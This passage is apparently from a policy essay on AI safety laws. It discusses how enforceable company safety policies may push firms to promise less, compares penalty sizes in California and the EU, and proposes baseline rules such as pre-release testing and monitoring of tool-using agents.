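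OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This is a sensible priority because most other safeguards depend on monitoring. But OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", and it doesn't propose who should make those judgments.

### Whether enforceable promises become weaker ones

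A law that makes a company follow its own policy gives the company a reason to promise less. If the invented company publishes the rule that its filter must stop 99 attacks in 100, it may break the law by releasing a model whose filter stops only 94. A competitor that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can release the same model with much less legal risk.

The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. The delay would cost the invented company $20 million, while one violation in California costs at most $1 million. Even if punishment were certain, waiting would cost more than the fine unless a court counted many violations. In the EU, if the company had $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $300 million, and waiting would be cheaper if the chance of that fine were more than one in 15. Small penalties give a company little reason to weaken its promises, but also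 little reason beyond bad publicity to keep them.

Companies can limit their legal exposure by keeping two documents. OpenAI has its legal framework and the *Preparedness Framework*, which it says may go beyond what the law requires. thezvi notes that Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

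Although the legal document is weaker in some respects, it can cover more incidents. OpenAI's covers those that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Keeping the documents separate may also let a company try ambitious rules without risking a lawsuit each time one proves impractical. But the stricter promise may not be the enforceable one. California's ban on false statements gives voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that drops a voluntary safeguard may break the law if it still claims to use it.

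In negligence cases, many American courts refuse to treat a company's breach of its own internal rules as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law does. These courts may consider the rules as evidence, but they decide the case on whether the company took reasonable care, so a company that promised little can still lose.

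Legislators could follow the same approach by setting a few minimums that apply to every company, even if its own policy promises less. These could include finishing the listed tests before release and running a monitor whenever an agent can use outside tools. For everything else, legislators could require each company to report truthfully whether it followed its policy and when its leaders overruled it, and reserve the heaviest penalties for lying.
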